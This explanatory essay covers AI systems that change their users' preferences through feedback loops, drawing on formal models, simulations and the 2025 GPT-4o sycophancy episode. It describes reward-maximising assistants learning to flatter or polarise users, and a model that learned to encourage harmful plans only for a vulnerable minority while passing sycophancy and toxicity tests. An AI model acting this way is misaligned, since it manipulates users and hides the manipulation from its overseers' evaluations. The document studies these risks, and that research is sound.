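The formula assumes that r(A) stays the same no matter when developers ask. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) notes that most RLHF systems fit one reward model to everyone's pooled answers, although even one person's judgments can shift with experience. Suppose that in January a group of users scores candid advice at 0.6 and flattery at 0.5, and that by June, after months of flattery, they score flattery at 0.9. According to the formula, 47.5% of them would choose flattery over candid advice in January and 57.4% in June. If a developer pools equal numbers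 of answers from both months, 52.5% will favour flattery, and the reward model will score flattery 0.1 points higher than candid advice. That matches the users' view in neither month, since they scored flattery 0.1 points lower in January and 0.3 points higher in June.

### A model in which preferences can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption that r is fixed. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts step by step and collects a reward at each step. Their version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, also keeps track of the person who gives the rewards. It has five parts:

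M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world, and s_t is the state at step t.
- Θ is the set of reward parameters the person could have, and θ_t is the person's parameters at step t.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI, and a_t is the action it takes at step t.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that the world and the person will be in a particular condition at the next step, given their present condition and the AI's action.
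- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score that a person with parameters θ gives to what happens in one step.

The important change is that, in T, the AI's action can affect the person's next parameters as well as the world. These parameters, θ, cover everything that affects the person's scores, including beliefs and moods. So if a user comes to believe wrongly that a flattering chatbot is accurate, their θ has changed, even if they value accuracy as much as before.

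Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more feature of the world, with a single reward function, hides a choice about which of a person's views to score each step by. The obvious option is to use whatever the person thinks at that step. But people also have views about times when they will think differently. For example, someone can object today to being flattered next year, even knowing that they would enjoy it by then.

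Carroll and colleagues judge whether an AI has influenced someone by comparing how the person's parameters develop with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every plan that does best by that objective changes this development. The definition includes changes that are only side effects.

### Ten sessions with an assistant

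Suppose an assistant discusses a user's quarrels in ten sessions, and in each one it can either give a candid verdict or flatter the user by taking their side. The user scores candid sessions at 0.6 throughout. They score flattering sessions at 0.5 at first, but at 0.9 after four of them, because they have come to like flattery. These numbers are invented for illustration.

The scores for ten candid sessions total 10 × 0.6 = 6.0. The scores for ten flattering sessions total 4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.9 = 7.4 if we use the score the user gives each session at the time. The total is different if we apply the user's first or last scores to all ten sessions.

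| Whose scores count | Ten candid sessions | Ten flattering sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The user at the time of each session | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| The user at the start | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| The user after the flattery | 6.0 | 9.0 |

A system that looks only one session ahead gives a candid verdict, because candour scores 0.6 and flattery scores 0.5. The user never gets used to flattery, so the system makes the same choice in all ten sessions. A system that maximises the user's total score over all ten sessions flatters from the beginning, because flattery totals 7.4 and candour totals 6.0.

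The second system doesn't intend to manipulate anyone; it picks the plan with the highest total expected score and treats the user's growing taste for flattery like any other predicted fact. At the end, the user would score the ten sessions they had at 9.0 and ten candid ones at 6.0, so the assistant would do well in a satisfaction survey. At the start, the same user would have preferred the candid assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for deciding which of a person's changing scores should count, and this example shows that the choice can change which assistant is judged better.

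The result depends heavily on how far ahead the system plans. Candour wins by 3.0 to 2.9 over five sessions, but flattery wins by 3.8 to 3.6 over six. With a longer plan, flattery can win even if it changes the user less. Over ten sessions, the user's later score for flattery must be above 0.67 for it to win, but over a hundred sessions it only has to be above about 0.604.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases in which the AI can change the person once and can't change them back. If the average score after the change can be higher than the best possible average without it, a system that maximises scores at the time will make the change whenever its planning horizon is long enough. Over a long enough period, the higher scores outweigh any initial loss.

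### What a short planning horizon prevents

The example suggests that a simple safeguard is to stop the system from planning far ahead. This rules out influence that takes longer than the plan, and it removes the incentive for influence that lowers the system's reward now and raises it only later. Much existing training already works this way. Carroll and colleagues note that when RLHF scores each reply separately, it can be read as looking only one turn ahead. The people who score the replies may also be paid raters who never use the chatbot for their own quarrels, in which case a change in its users wouldn't directly affect the training data.

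But a short horizon doesn't help when influencing the user raises the reward immediately. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, over half of the participants chose to continue with the sycophantic chatbot after a few short conversations. An assistant that plans only one session ahead will flatter anyone who already prefers flattery. A single reply can also persuade the person rating it, for instance by sounding so authoritative that the rater believes it before rating it.

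In such cases a longer horizon can even help. Suppose a user scores the first flattering session at 0.7 but then stops trusting the assistant and scores every later session at 0.4, whatever it says. A system that plans one session ahead flatters immediately and totals 4.3. A system that plans all ten sessions stays candid until the last one, when flattery can't lower any later scores, and totals 6.1. Clickbait works similarly, because a misleading headline gets a click today but makes people less willing to click later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons for its recommendations.

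Influence can also begin by accident. Chatbots vary their replies, and users may arrive with habits they picked up from another company's product. In the ten-session example, each past flattering session shortens the horizon a system needs for further flattery to be worthwhile.

| Flattering sessions so far | Shortest plan for which flattery wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 sessions |
| 1 | 5 sessions |
| 2 | 3 sessions |
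| 3 | 2 sessions |
| 4 | 1 session |

After four sessions of accidental flattery, even the system that looks only one session ahead flatters the user from then on, because flattery now scores 0.9 and the alternative scores 0.6. This happens even though the system never had an incentive to change the user.

### How retraining can lengthen the horizon

Repeated retraining can have the same effect as planning far ahead, even if the system chooses only one reply at a time. Suppose a company trains a program to predict, for each kind of reply, a user's total score from the current session through the tenth, given how many flattering sessions the user has had. The assistant picks the kind of reply with the higher prediction, and the company regularly retrains the program on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this procedure converges on the same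 behavior as planning the whole sequence.

In the ten-session example, suppose the assistant starts out candid with everyone but occasionally flatters at random, so that the company has some data on every kind of user. After the first retraining, the assistant flatters users who have had four flattering sessions, because they score flattery higher than candor. It is now worthwhile to flatter users who have had three such sessions, because the assistant will then flatter them again and they will score that flattery at 0.9. The second retraining therefore leads the assistant to flatter these users too. The third does the same for users who have had two flattering sessions, and the fourth for users who have had one. After the fifth, the assistant flatters new users from their first session, although nobody programmed it to change users for the sake of higher scores later.

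In practice, the predictions would contain errors, and users would change for other reasons while the company collected data. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much these problems would weaken the effect. The procedure also depends on the company choosing a long-term measure, such as total satisfaction or time spent in the app. If the company scored each session separately, retraining alone would not spread flattery to new users in this way.

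Selection among competing systems can favour those that improve their own future conditions, even when each system is trained only on immediate rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a simple game in which a learning program that cooperates loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next move. They designed the programs to count only the present move, which should have kept them from ever cooperating, and programs that trained alone almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the surviving programs cooperated. Each program still learned only from the present move, but selection favoured those whose earlier cooperation had raised their later scores.

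A company that tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the best-rated one is also selecting. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) notes that companies often update their models on fresh user preferences or on comparisons between versions, and that users' preferences may drift towards what the models already do. It calls this a plausible way for a trait such as sycophancy to grow stronger. Its own experiments used a different method, training models on documents that earlier models had written, and traits rarely grew stronger. These experiments don't show what happens when people are part of the loop.

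### Lessons from recommender systems

These concerns began with systems that recommend news and videos. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, argued that a recommender rewarded for long-term engagement might learn to change its users as well as serve them. Krueger and colleagues called the broader phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, in which a program's behaviour changes the data it later receives. A recommender that has to predict clicks can score higher on the usual measure of accuracy either by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict.

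They also distinguish changes in what each user wants from changes in who the users are. If people who dislike flattery stop using a chatbot, the average user rating of its flattering replies will rise even though nobody has changed their mind. This is the self-selection problem from studies of AI companions, but here it affects the training data.

To remove the incentive, Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another program would benefit from any change it made. This worked well in their simple games but not in a simulated news service, where the program's choices changed both users' interests and how often they returned. In that simulation, selection among competing recommenders produced more accurate predictions sooner and made users' interests drift faster and further.

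In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated political recommendations. Their program consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because users then clicked more reliably on later ones that matched their new views. The program could learn this strategy from a record of clicks, without observing anyone's opinions, because its recommendations affected the opinions that influenced those clicks.

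*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation closest to the ten-session example. They compared recommenders over ten steps with simulated users and scored the results both by the users' preferences at the time and by their initial preferences.

| Recommender | Score by preferences at the time | Score by initial preferences |
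|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans over the whole sequence | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Plans over the whole sequence, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

Planning ahead made users more satisfied by their current standards, but it left them with content they would originally have valued at slightly below zero. The recommender that looked one step ahead also pulled users towards the same preferences, though less strongly. The penalty worked in the simulation, but its good result in the last column is unsurprising because the researchers trained that recommender partly on the users' initial preferences.

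All of this evidence comes from simulated people. In the last simulation, the researchers deliberately made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that shifting users toward those preferences would increase the system's reward. The results show that ordinary training methods can find and exploit such an opportunity, but not how often it arises with real users.

Keeping everyone's preferences as they are is not the answer either. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) explores stationary preferences as a goal for recommenders, but a chatbot that pursued this goal strictly would have to withhold good arguments that might change its users' preferences. Krueger and colleagues prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences, which is different from one with an incentive to preserve them.

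### Noise and movement

Random variation in people's ratings, like the day-to-day changes that Boerstler and colleagues found, averages out as a developer collects more ratings. If a user's ratings of flattery vary around a settled score with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of n independent ratings has a typical error of 0.5/√n.

If the settled score has moved to 0.9 before the developer collects the ratings, the average will approach 0.9. Its typical distance from the original score is

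√(0.4² + 0.5²/n)

where 0.4 is how far the score has moved. More ratings shrink the second term but leave the first untouched.

| Number of ratings | Typical error if the score stays at 0.5 | Typical distance from 0.5 if the score has moved to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

If using an AI has changed raters' preferences, 10,000 ratings collected afterwards will give the developer a very precise estimate of the new score but no sign that it was once different. Collecting more ratings also fails to correct other systematic errors, such as raters always having overvalued flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how this kind of bias in the data can carry through to a chatbot's behaviour. A before-and-after trial with a comparison group can reveal a change in raters' preferences, but not a constant bias, which leaves ratings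 stable over time.

Whether the distance of 0.4 is an error depends on why the score moved. People also change their minds for good reasons, and then the old ratings are misleading. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system tied to people's past preferences will fit them less and less well as society changes. *Controllable AI* cites work showing that a system can limit its losses from changing preferences by giving comparisons less weight as they age.

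Giving recent sessions more weight makes things worse if the AI caused the change. In the ten-session example, flattery receives four scores of 0.5 and then six of 0.9, which average 0.74. If each session counts half as much as the one after it, the average is 0.89. The system adapts faster to the user it has changed and discards most of the record of what the user thought before.

A deeper objection is that there may never have been a fixed score to recover. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on research showing that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so their answers depend on the wording and on whether they have to choose or rate. They also separate immediate wants from goals, commitments and values. A user could score a flattering session at 0.9 because it felt good and still believe that a good adviser tells the truth. The user's ratings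 would have changed but not their values, and a reward model trained only on the ratings couldn't distinguish this from a real change in values. Kanwal and Tran therefore want developers to control how far and how fast a system shifts people's preferences, instead of treating the latest ratings as the goal.

Feedback between people and models doesn't have to run out of control. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) models how users' preferences and the retrained system keep changing each other. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that, for several kinds of repeated retraining with suitable safeguards, even a small signal the model can't affect may be enough to overcome strong feedback.

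Suppose a tenth of the ratings in each round come from people the chatbot hasn't influenced, who score flattery at 0.5, and the rest come from users who have adopted the previous version's score. If that score starts at 0.9, the next version's score is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.86. It falls to about 0.64 after ten rounds and about 0.55 after twenty. Without the uninfluenced raters, it would stay at 0.9. To get this correction, a company would need raters whose views on flattery don't come from a chatbot, and they will be harder to find as more people use chatbots.

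## Is there evidence that the change feeds back into what the AI learns?

An AI system can distort its own learning target only if it changes people, those people give different feedback as a result, and that feedback changes the next version of the AI. There is some evidence for each step, but no study appears to have traced a moral shift in real users through to a model trained on their feedback. Most of the evidence on the second and third steps concerns fairness in a game, how much people like a chatbot, or whether a face looks sad.

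For moral judgment, the first link has the best support. Lyu and colleagues found that people who had discussed dilemmas with opposing chatbots still judged those dilemmas differently two weeks later. But the researchers didn't ask these people to rate any chatbot's replies, so nobody knows whether the change would have shown up in training data.

### People who know they are training an AI

Research on the second link has mostly used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers each. They told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the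 control group, but did not reject more offers of $4 to $6.

In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when only other participants would face the AI, so they weren't just trying to earn more later. They gave up very little, though. In the first experiment, participants received 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so refusing $3 cost them at most 15 cents.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments. The researchers also invited people back two or three days after the first session, which took about five minutes, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. They told everyone that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before kept rejecting more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour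 had become a habit. Participants may also have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent.

These results show that people's choices can change when they know an AI will learn from those choices, and that the change can outlast the training. They don't show whether people give different feedback after an AI has changed their views. No AI had changed the participants' views about fairness, and they presumably rejected more offers because they wanted to teach the AI to be fair. The game also measures people's choices rather than their judgments about what is wrong.

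Later work suggests that this effect may be uncommon in ordinary use. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but chose not to read how. They played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. The people who read the details may already have cared more about fairness. If most chatbot users also skip such notices, few will change their feedback for this reason.

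*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examined whether people train an AI by intuition or deliberation. This time the AI would learn how to respond to offers, so participants who wanted more money should have accepted unfair offers to teach the AI to accept them too. Participants instead rejected unfair offers, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign of intuition. But people could also decide through deliberation that they prefer a fair AI to a few more cents.

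### Ratings that change with use

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues gives more direct evidence that using an AI changes the feedback people give it. After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful their chatbot was. In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, both because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and because they found the others more so. The versions scored about the same for helpfulness, and this didn't change significantly over the month.

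Companies usually collect ratings after a single interaction, when a warm chatbot has its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate people's lasting approval. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would think warmth mattered nearly three times as much to users as it did by the twentieth session.

The AI caused this preference drift, but the direction is the opposite of that in the ten-session example, where the user came to like flattery more. Retraining on the later ratings would reward the next chatbot less for being warm.

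Other measures moved the other way. Users of the warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants grew sadder when conversations ended while liking the chatbot less. A company that trained its next model on these people's ratings might make it less warm, whereas training on how often they came back might make it warmer.

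People who label data for a living may also change as they use AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that an AI had suggested, and those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. If using AI makes people like it more, more of its errors could end up in the next set of training data. However, the finding is only a correlation, over half of the annotators didn't answer the questions about their attitudes, and the task had objectively correct answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort their ratings and that the distortion persists in the reward model.

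### From feedback to the next model

Preference learning works by changing models in response to feedback, but it is less obvious that a model will learn to exploit a small group of users whose feedback rewards bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

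In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as steal or take drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, even though its developer had already trained it to be safe. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement, and described these users in ways that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage this group's harmful plans while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as before training.

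Two safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another AI to filter out harmful conversations often worked better, but it could also encourage subtler manipulation. In a booking task, the model stopped falsely claiming that it had booked a ticket and instead tried to talk users out of the trip.

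The researchers decided in advance which therapy users would be susceptible, so this result concerns only the third link. It suggests that if months of flattery led even a few real users to reward harmful encouragement, a model could learn to give it to them. Williams and colleagues also tried planning up to ten steps ahead, which in theory should make manipulation worse. They found no significant increase in harmful behaviour over planning one or two steps ahead, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence against the theory.

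Two companies have since reported that feedback from real users changed their chatbots in unwanted ways. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it.

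OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if users tire of an ingratiating chatbot, as participants in the four-week trial did, but not if they come to like flattery.

The other company is Meta, whose users can leave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction on a chatbot's reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these reactions and used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, giving the Love reward a small weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and giving it a larger weight raised the rate by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more "bubbly", and over-optimising for the reward could make it repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

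The Love reward model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to refusals. This is the Meta result most relevant to morality, since it suggests that users' reactions could teach a model to refuse less often when it should refuse. Meta included a safety reward to prevent this, but safety and helpfulness scores still fell somewhat as Meta gave the Love reward more weight. Neither company reports whether earlier versions of its chatbot had changed what users rewarded.

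### Studies of the whole loop

Glickman and Sharot (2024) come closest to demonstrating a complete loop with real people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers labeled the sets "sad" 65% of the time.

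A new group then judged more faces, and saw the network's answer after giving each of their own. The share of faces they called "sad" rose from about 50% beforehand to 56% on average during the session and 61% in its last part. When another group saw people's answers instead, their own answers didn't change significantly.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. If a network can't tell the sets apart and 53% of the answers are "sad", it will be right most often by always answering "sad". When the researchers trained it on random answers with this slight imbalance, it did that. Preference learning could go wrong in the same way. If 52.5% of users prefer flattery to candour, as in the pooled example of January and June ratings, a chatbot trained only to get the highest score would flatter everyone.

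The first group's bias of 3 percentage points became 15 points in the network and about 6 in the second group. The bias might have grown again if the researchers had trained another network on the second group's answers, but they didn't, so the AI never learned from the people it had influenced.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar influence on a social judgment. The image generator Stable Diffusion showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing these pictures, people more often chose a white man when asked who was most likely to be a financial manager. Such a bias can lead to unfair treatment, but it isn't a judgment about right and wrong. In a separate task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so learning from AI can also correct mistakes, although it is much harder to tell which moral judgments are mistakes.

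Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that such loops could eventually lead whole populations to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown number from their own observations and from an AI that combines everyone's estimates. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They therefore become too confident and pass that confidence back to the AI. The group settles on a false value if

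n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here n is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, both weights only have to be slightly above 0.1. The recycled confidence then grows exponentially, while new observations add the same amount of evidence each round, so early errors are never corrected. The proof shows that the group will miss the true value, but not by how much.

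Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents run by a small language model. The agents held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions, and on all four topics they converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation can't show how much real people would trust it.

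The researchers' data on real users come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers analysed the most active 1% of users individually, the effect was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

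This measure tracks the topics people write about, not their beliefs. If everyone started asking about abortion, variety would fall even if they disagreed about it more than ever. The data also can't show that the updated models had learned from people whom earlier versions had changed. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why variety dropped and call for randomised trials with people.

### What could weaken the loop

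The effects may be too small to build on each other, but nobody has measured how much of a moral shift one round of training and use would pass on. If each round passes on a tenth of the previous shift, an initial shift of 1 grows to only about 1.11. If each round passes on half, the total reaches 2. The shift grows without limit only if each round passes on all of the previous shift or more. In the experiment with faces, the second group's bias was about twice the first group's, but those participants saw the network's answer 300 times in one session and had little reason to care about the question. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument shifted a vote by only about 1 percentage point.

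Paid raters could also interrupt the loop, because they aren't necessarily the people the chatbot has changed. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers typically prefer raters with a minimum level of education, and OpenAI selected raters for GPT-3 who often agreed with one another. Han and colleagues see the difference between raters and users as a flaw, since raters may not know what users want, but here it is a safeguard. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will score it, so it can't target that person's weaknesses. This protection will weaken if companies rely more on users' reactions.

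Written principles give a company a standard that doesn't change with its users' ratings. OpenAI's principles, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the flattering update. They didn't prevent the release, because OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted users' positive reactions over the doubts of some expert testers. OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, but the change had been sudden and easy to notice. If a chatbot and its users changed together over several years, fewer people would notice that anything was wrong.

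Finally, chatbots may push users in different directions. Suppose half of a company's users become more attached to moral rules and the other half become less attached by the same amount. The average of their ratings won't change, so a model trained on everyone's feedback will learn nothing from either shift. But if both halves also come to enjoy agreement more, that change won't cancel out, and the model will learn to agree with everyone.

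Personalised chatbots could stop opposite shifts from cancelling out, because each would learn mainly from its own user. Qiu and colleagues argue that this would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. In their model, however, a loop with a single user locks in only if λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1, so at least one of the two, the user or the AI, must give the other's belief more weight than its own. Most people probably don't trust a chatbot that much, but some who rely heavily on one might.

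## Whose judgments should an AI learn from if using it has changed them?

A loop between a chatbot and its users is harmful only if it spreads bad changes, and ratings alone don't show which changes are bad. Consider two invented users. Ruth used to apologise to her sister after losing her temper. After a year of discussing their quarrels with a chatbot that takes her side, she no longer thinks she owes anyone an apology. Omar manages a café and tells his staff their shifts two days ahead. The chatbot that helps him with the schedule points out that staff with children can't arrange childcare so late, and he comes to think that he has been treating them badly. Ruth now rates replies higher when they support her, and Omar rates them higher when they consider his staff.

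Most people would say that Ruth's change was corruption and Omar's was moral learning. But Ruth may have been right to stop apologising if, for example, her sister had bullied her for years. Some changes are neither corruption nor learning. A person who comes to care slightly more about loyalty and slightly less about candour may not have become a better or worse person.

### Where the old judgments came from

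A developer could use the judgments people held before they used AI, but other things had shaped those judgments too. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, Elster (2016) calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what the person can get. He uses the idea to question whether a society should aim to satisfy people's wants. Keeping the grapes from the fox denies him nothing he wants, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

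Upbringing can shape moral judgments in a similar way. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. A chatbot that learned her considered values would help her suppress the desire, though Friedman thinks she might be more autonomous if she acted on it.

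Older technologies have also changed moral views. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, point out that people with only a wired telephone needed no excuse for being unreachable when they were out, whereas people with mobile phones may have to explain themselves. Mechanical ventilators kept bodies alive after the brain had stopped working, which raised new questions about organ donation and led to a new definition of death. Danaher and Sætra list six ways in which technology changes morality, including new options, new relationships and new ways of seeing a situation. These are changes in what people believe is right, which may or may not bring them closer to what is right, so knowing that AI caused a change doesn't settle whether the change was good.

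### Eight ways to count changing scores

Carroll and colleagues, whose model allows an AI's actions to change the person who scores them, compare eight criteria for deciding whose scores count.

| Criterion | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
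| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in old views, and can still push people away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have given without the AI | Gives up on improving those views, and still permits some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI may not alter how their views develop | Often leaves the AI nothing to do |
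| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one outlook that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the outlook, and the AI may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI had done nothing | Often only doing nothing passes |

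In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if an AI showed him some, he would become a believer and want more. In another, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if an AI encouraged him to become one, he would come to hate the life. The researchers find that every criterion they examine either permits influence that people could reasonably object to or is so cautious that the AI can hardly act.

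They also give a reason why there may be no formula of this kind that works everywhere. The same influence on Bob can seem desirable if his story changes but all the numbers stay the same. Ruth's and Omar's scores could likewise move by the same amounts, and a criterion that uses only the scores would have to treat them alike.

### Before, during or after

Training on people's initial judgments removes the most obvious incentive to change them, because changing someone's mind later can't raise the score. It would also stop Ruth's new taste for support from affecting the next model. But it would tie Omar's chatbot to a view he now rejects. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy habits of thought because its user endorsed them at the start. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that systems trained this way could slow moral change by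 anchoring people to values that are becoming obsolete. Initial judgments also don't reliably protect people from influence. Derek starts out wanting to be a poet, so an AI that follows his initial scores will push him into a life he will hate.

Developers could ask people again every year, but people will just repeat their old answers if the AI has kept their views fixed. Earlier judgments should count for much more when the person has deliberately asked to be held to them, which Ruth never did. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. Her earlier instruction gives the assistant a reason to hesitate before ordering it.

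The case for using people's current judgments is that they are entitled to change their minds. Ruth could reasonably resent an assistant that overruled her on behalf of the person she was last year. But a system that maximises the scores people give at each moment can raise its total by changing the people. Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100 and each later one at 100, so over three or more steps the system scores higher by converting him. These two points concern different decisions. An assistant can do what Ruth asks today without the company using her ratings to train its next model, where they would affect the advice everyone else gets.

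People make their final judgments with hindsight. Omar has now run his café both ways and can compare them. But Ruth also prefers her new view, and Bob would prefer his after his conversion. If only the final scores count, converting Bob is worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots comes close to using this criterion, because raters judge a reply only after reading it.

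Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains why being glad of a choice afterwards is little evidence that it was the better one. Suppose a reader is choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one, and will become so absorbed in either that they will be glad they chose it. Since they would be glad either way, their gladness can't show which book to choose. Pettigrew thinks the reader should compare how good the bleak book will seem if they read it with how good the cheerful one will seem if they read that instead, and should also consider how good each seems now.

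### Weighing one self against another

Pettigrew came to this problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He expected that parenthood might change his values, so that time with the child would matter more to him than time with friends. He compares a person to an institution whose members are that person's past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. Leaving out uncertainty about what will happen, the value of an option a is a weighted average:

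V(a) = α₁U₁(a) + α₂U₂(a) + … + αₙUₙ(a)

Here Uᵢ(a) is how good option a seems to the self at time i, and αᵢ is that self's weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. A self gets more weight if it is psychologically closer to the present self, shares more of its values, or made sacrifices that benefit the present self. If Ruth's earlier self worked for years to make peace with her sister, and Ruth still enjoys the results, she may owe that self's values some weight.

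The result depends heavily on the weights. In the earlier example of ten sessions with an assistant, the user's first self scored candour at 6.0 and flattery at 5.0, while the later, flattered self scored flattery at 9.0. If the first self has weight α and the flattered self has weight 1 − α, flattery's weighted score is 5α + 9(1 − α), which exceeds candour's 6.0 whenever α is below 0.75. The flattered self shares fewer values with the first, so it should have less weight, but somebody would have to judge how much less.

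This theory is also hard to apply to AI because Pettigrew wrote it for people making choices about their own lives. In one of his examples, a diner can take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and then eat the sorbet, or take a pill that makes them hate both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream and then eat the ice cream, which they hate slightly less. Pettigrew thinks the first option is obviously better, and it is for someone who chooses to take the pill. But if a restaurant secretly put that pill in the starter, its customers would have good reason to complain, even though they would enjoy the sorbet just as much.

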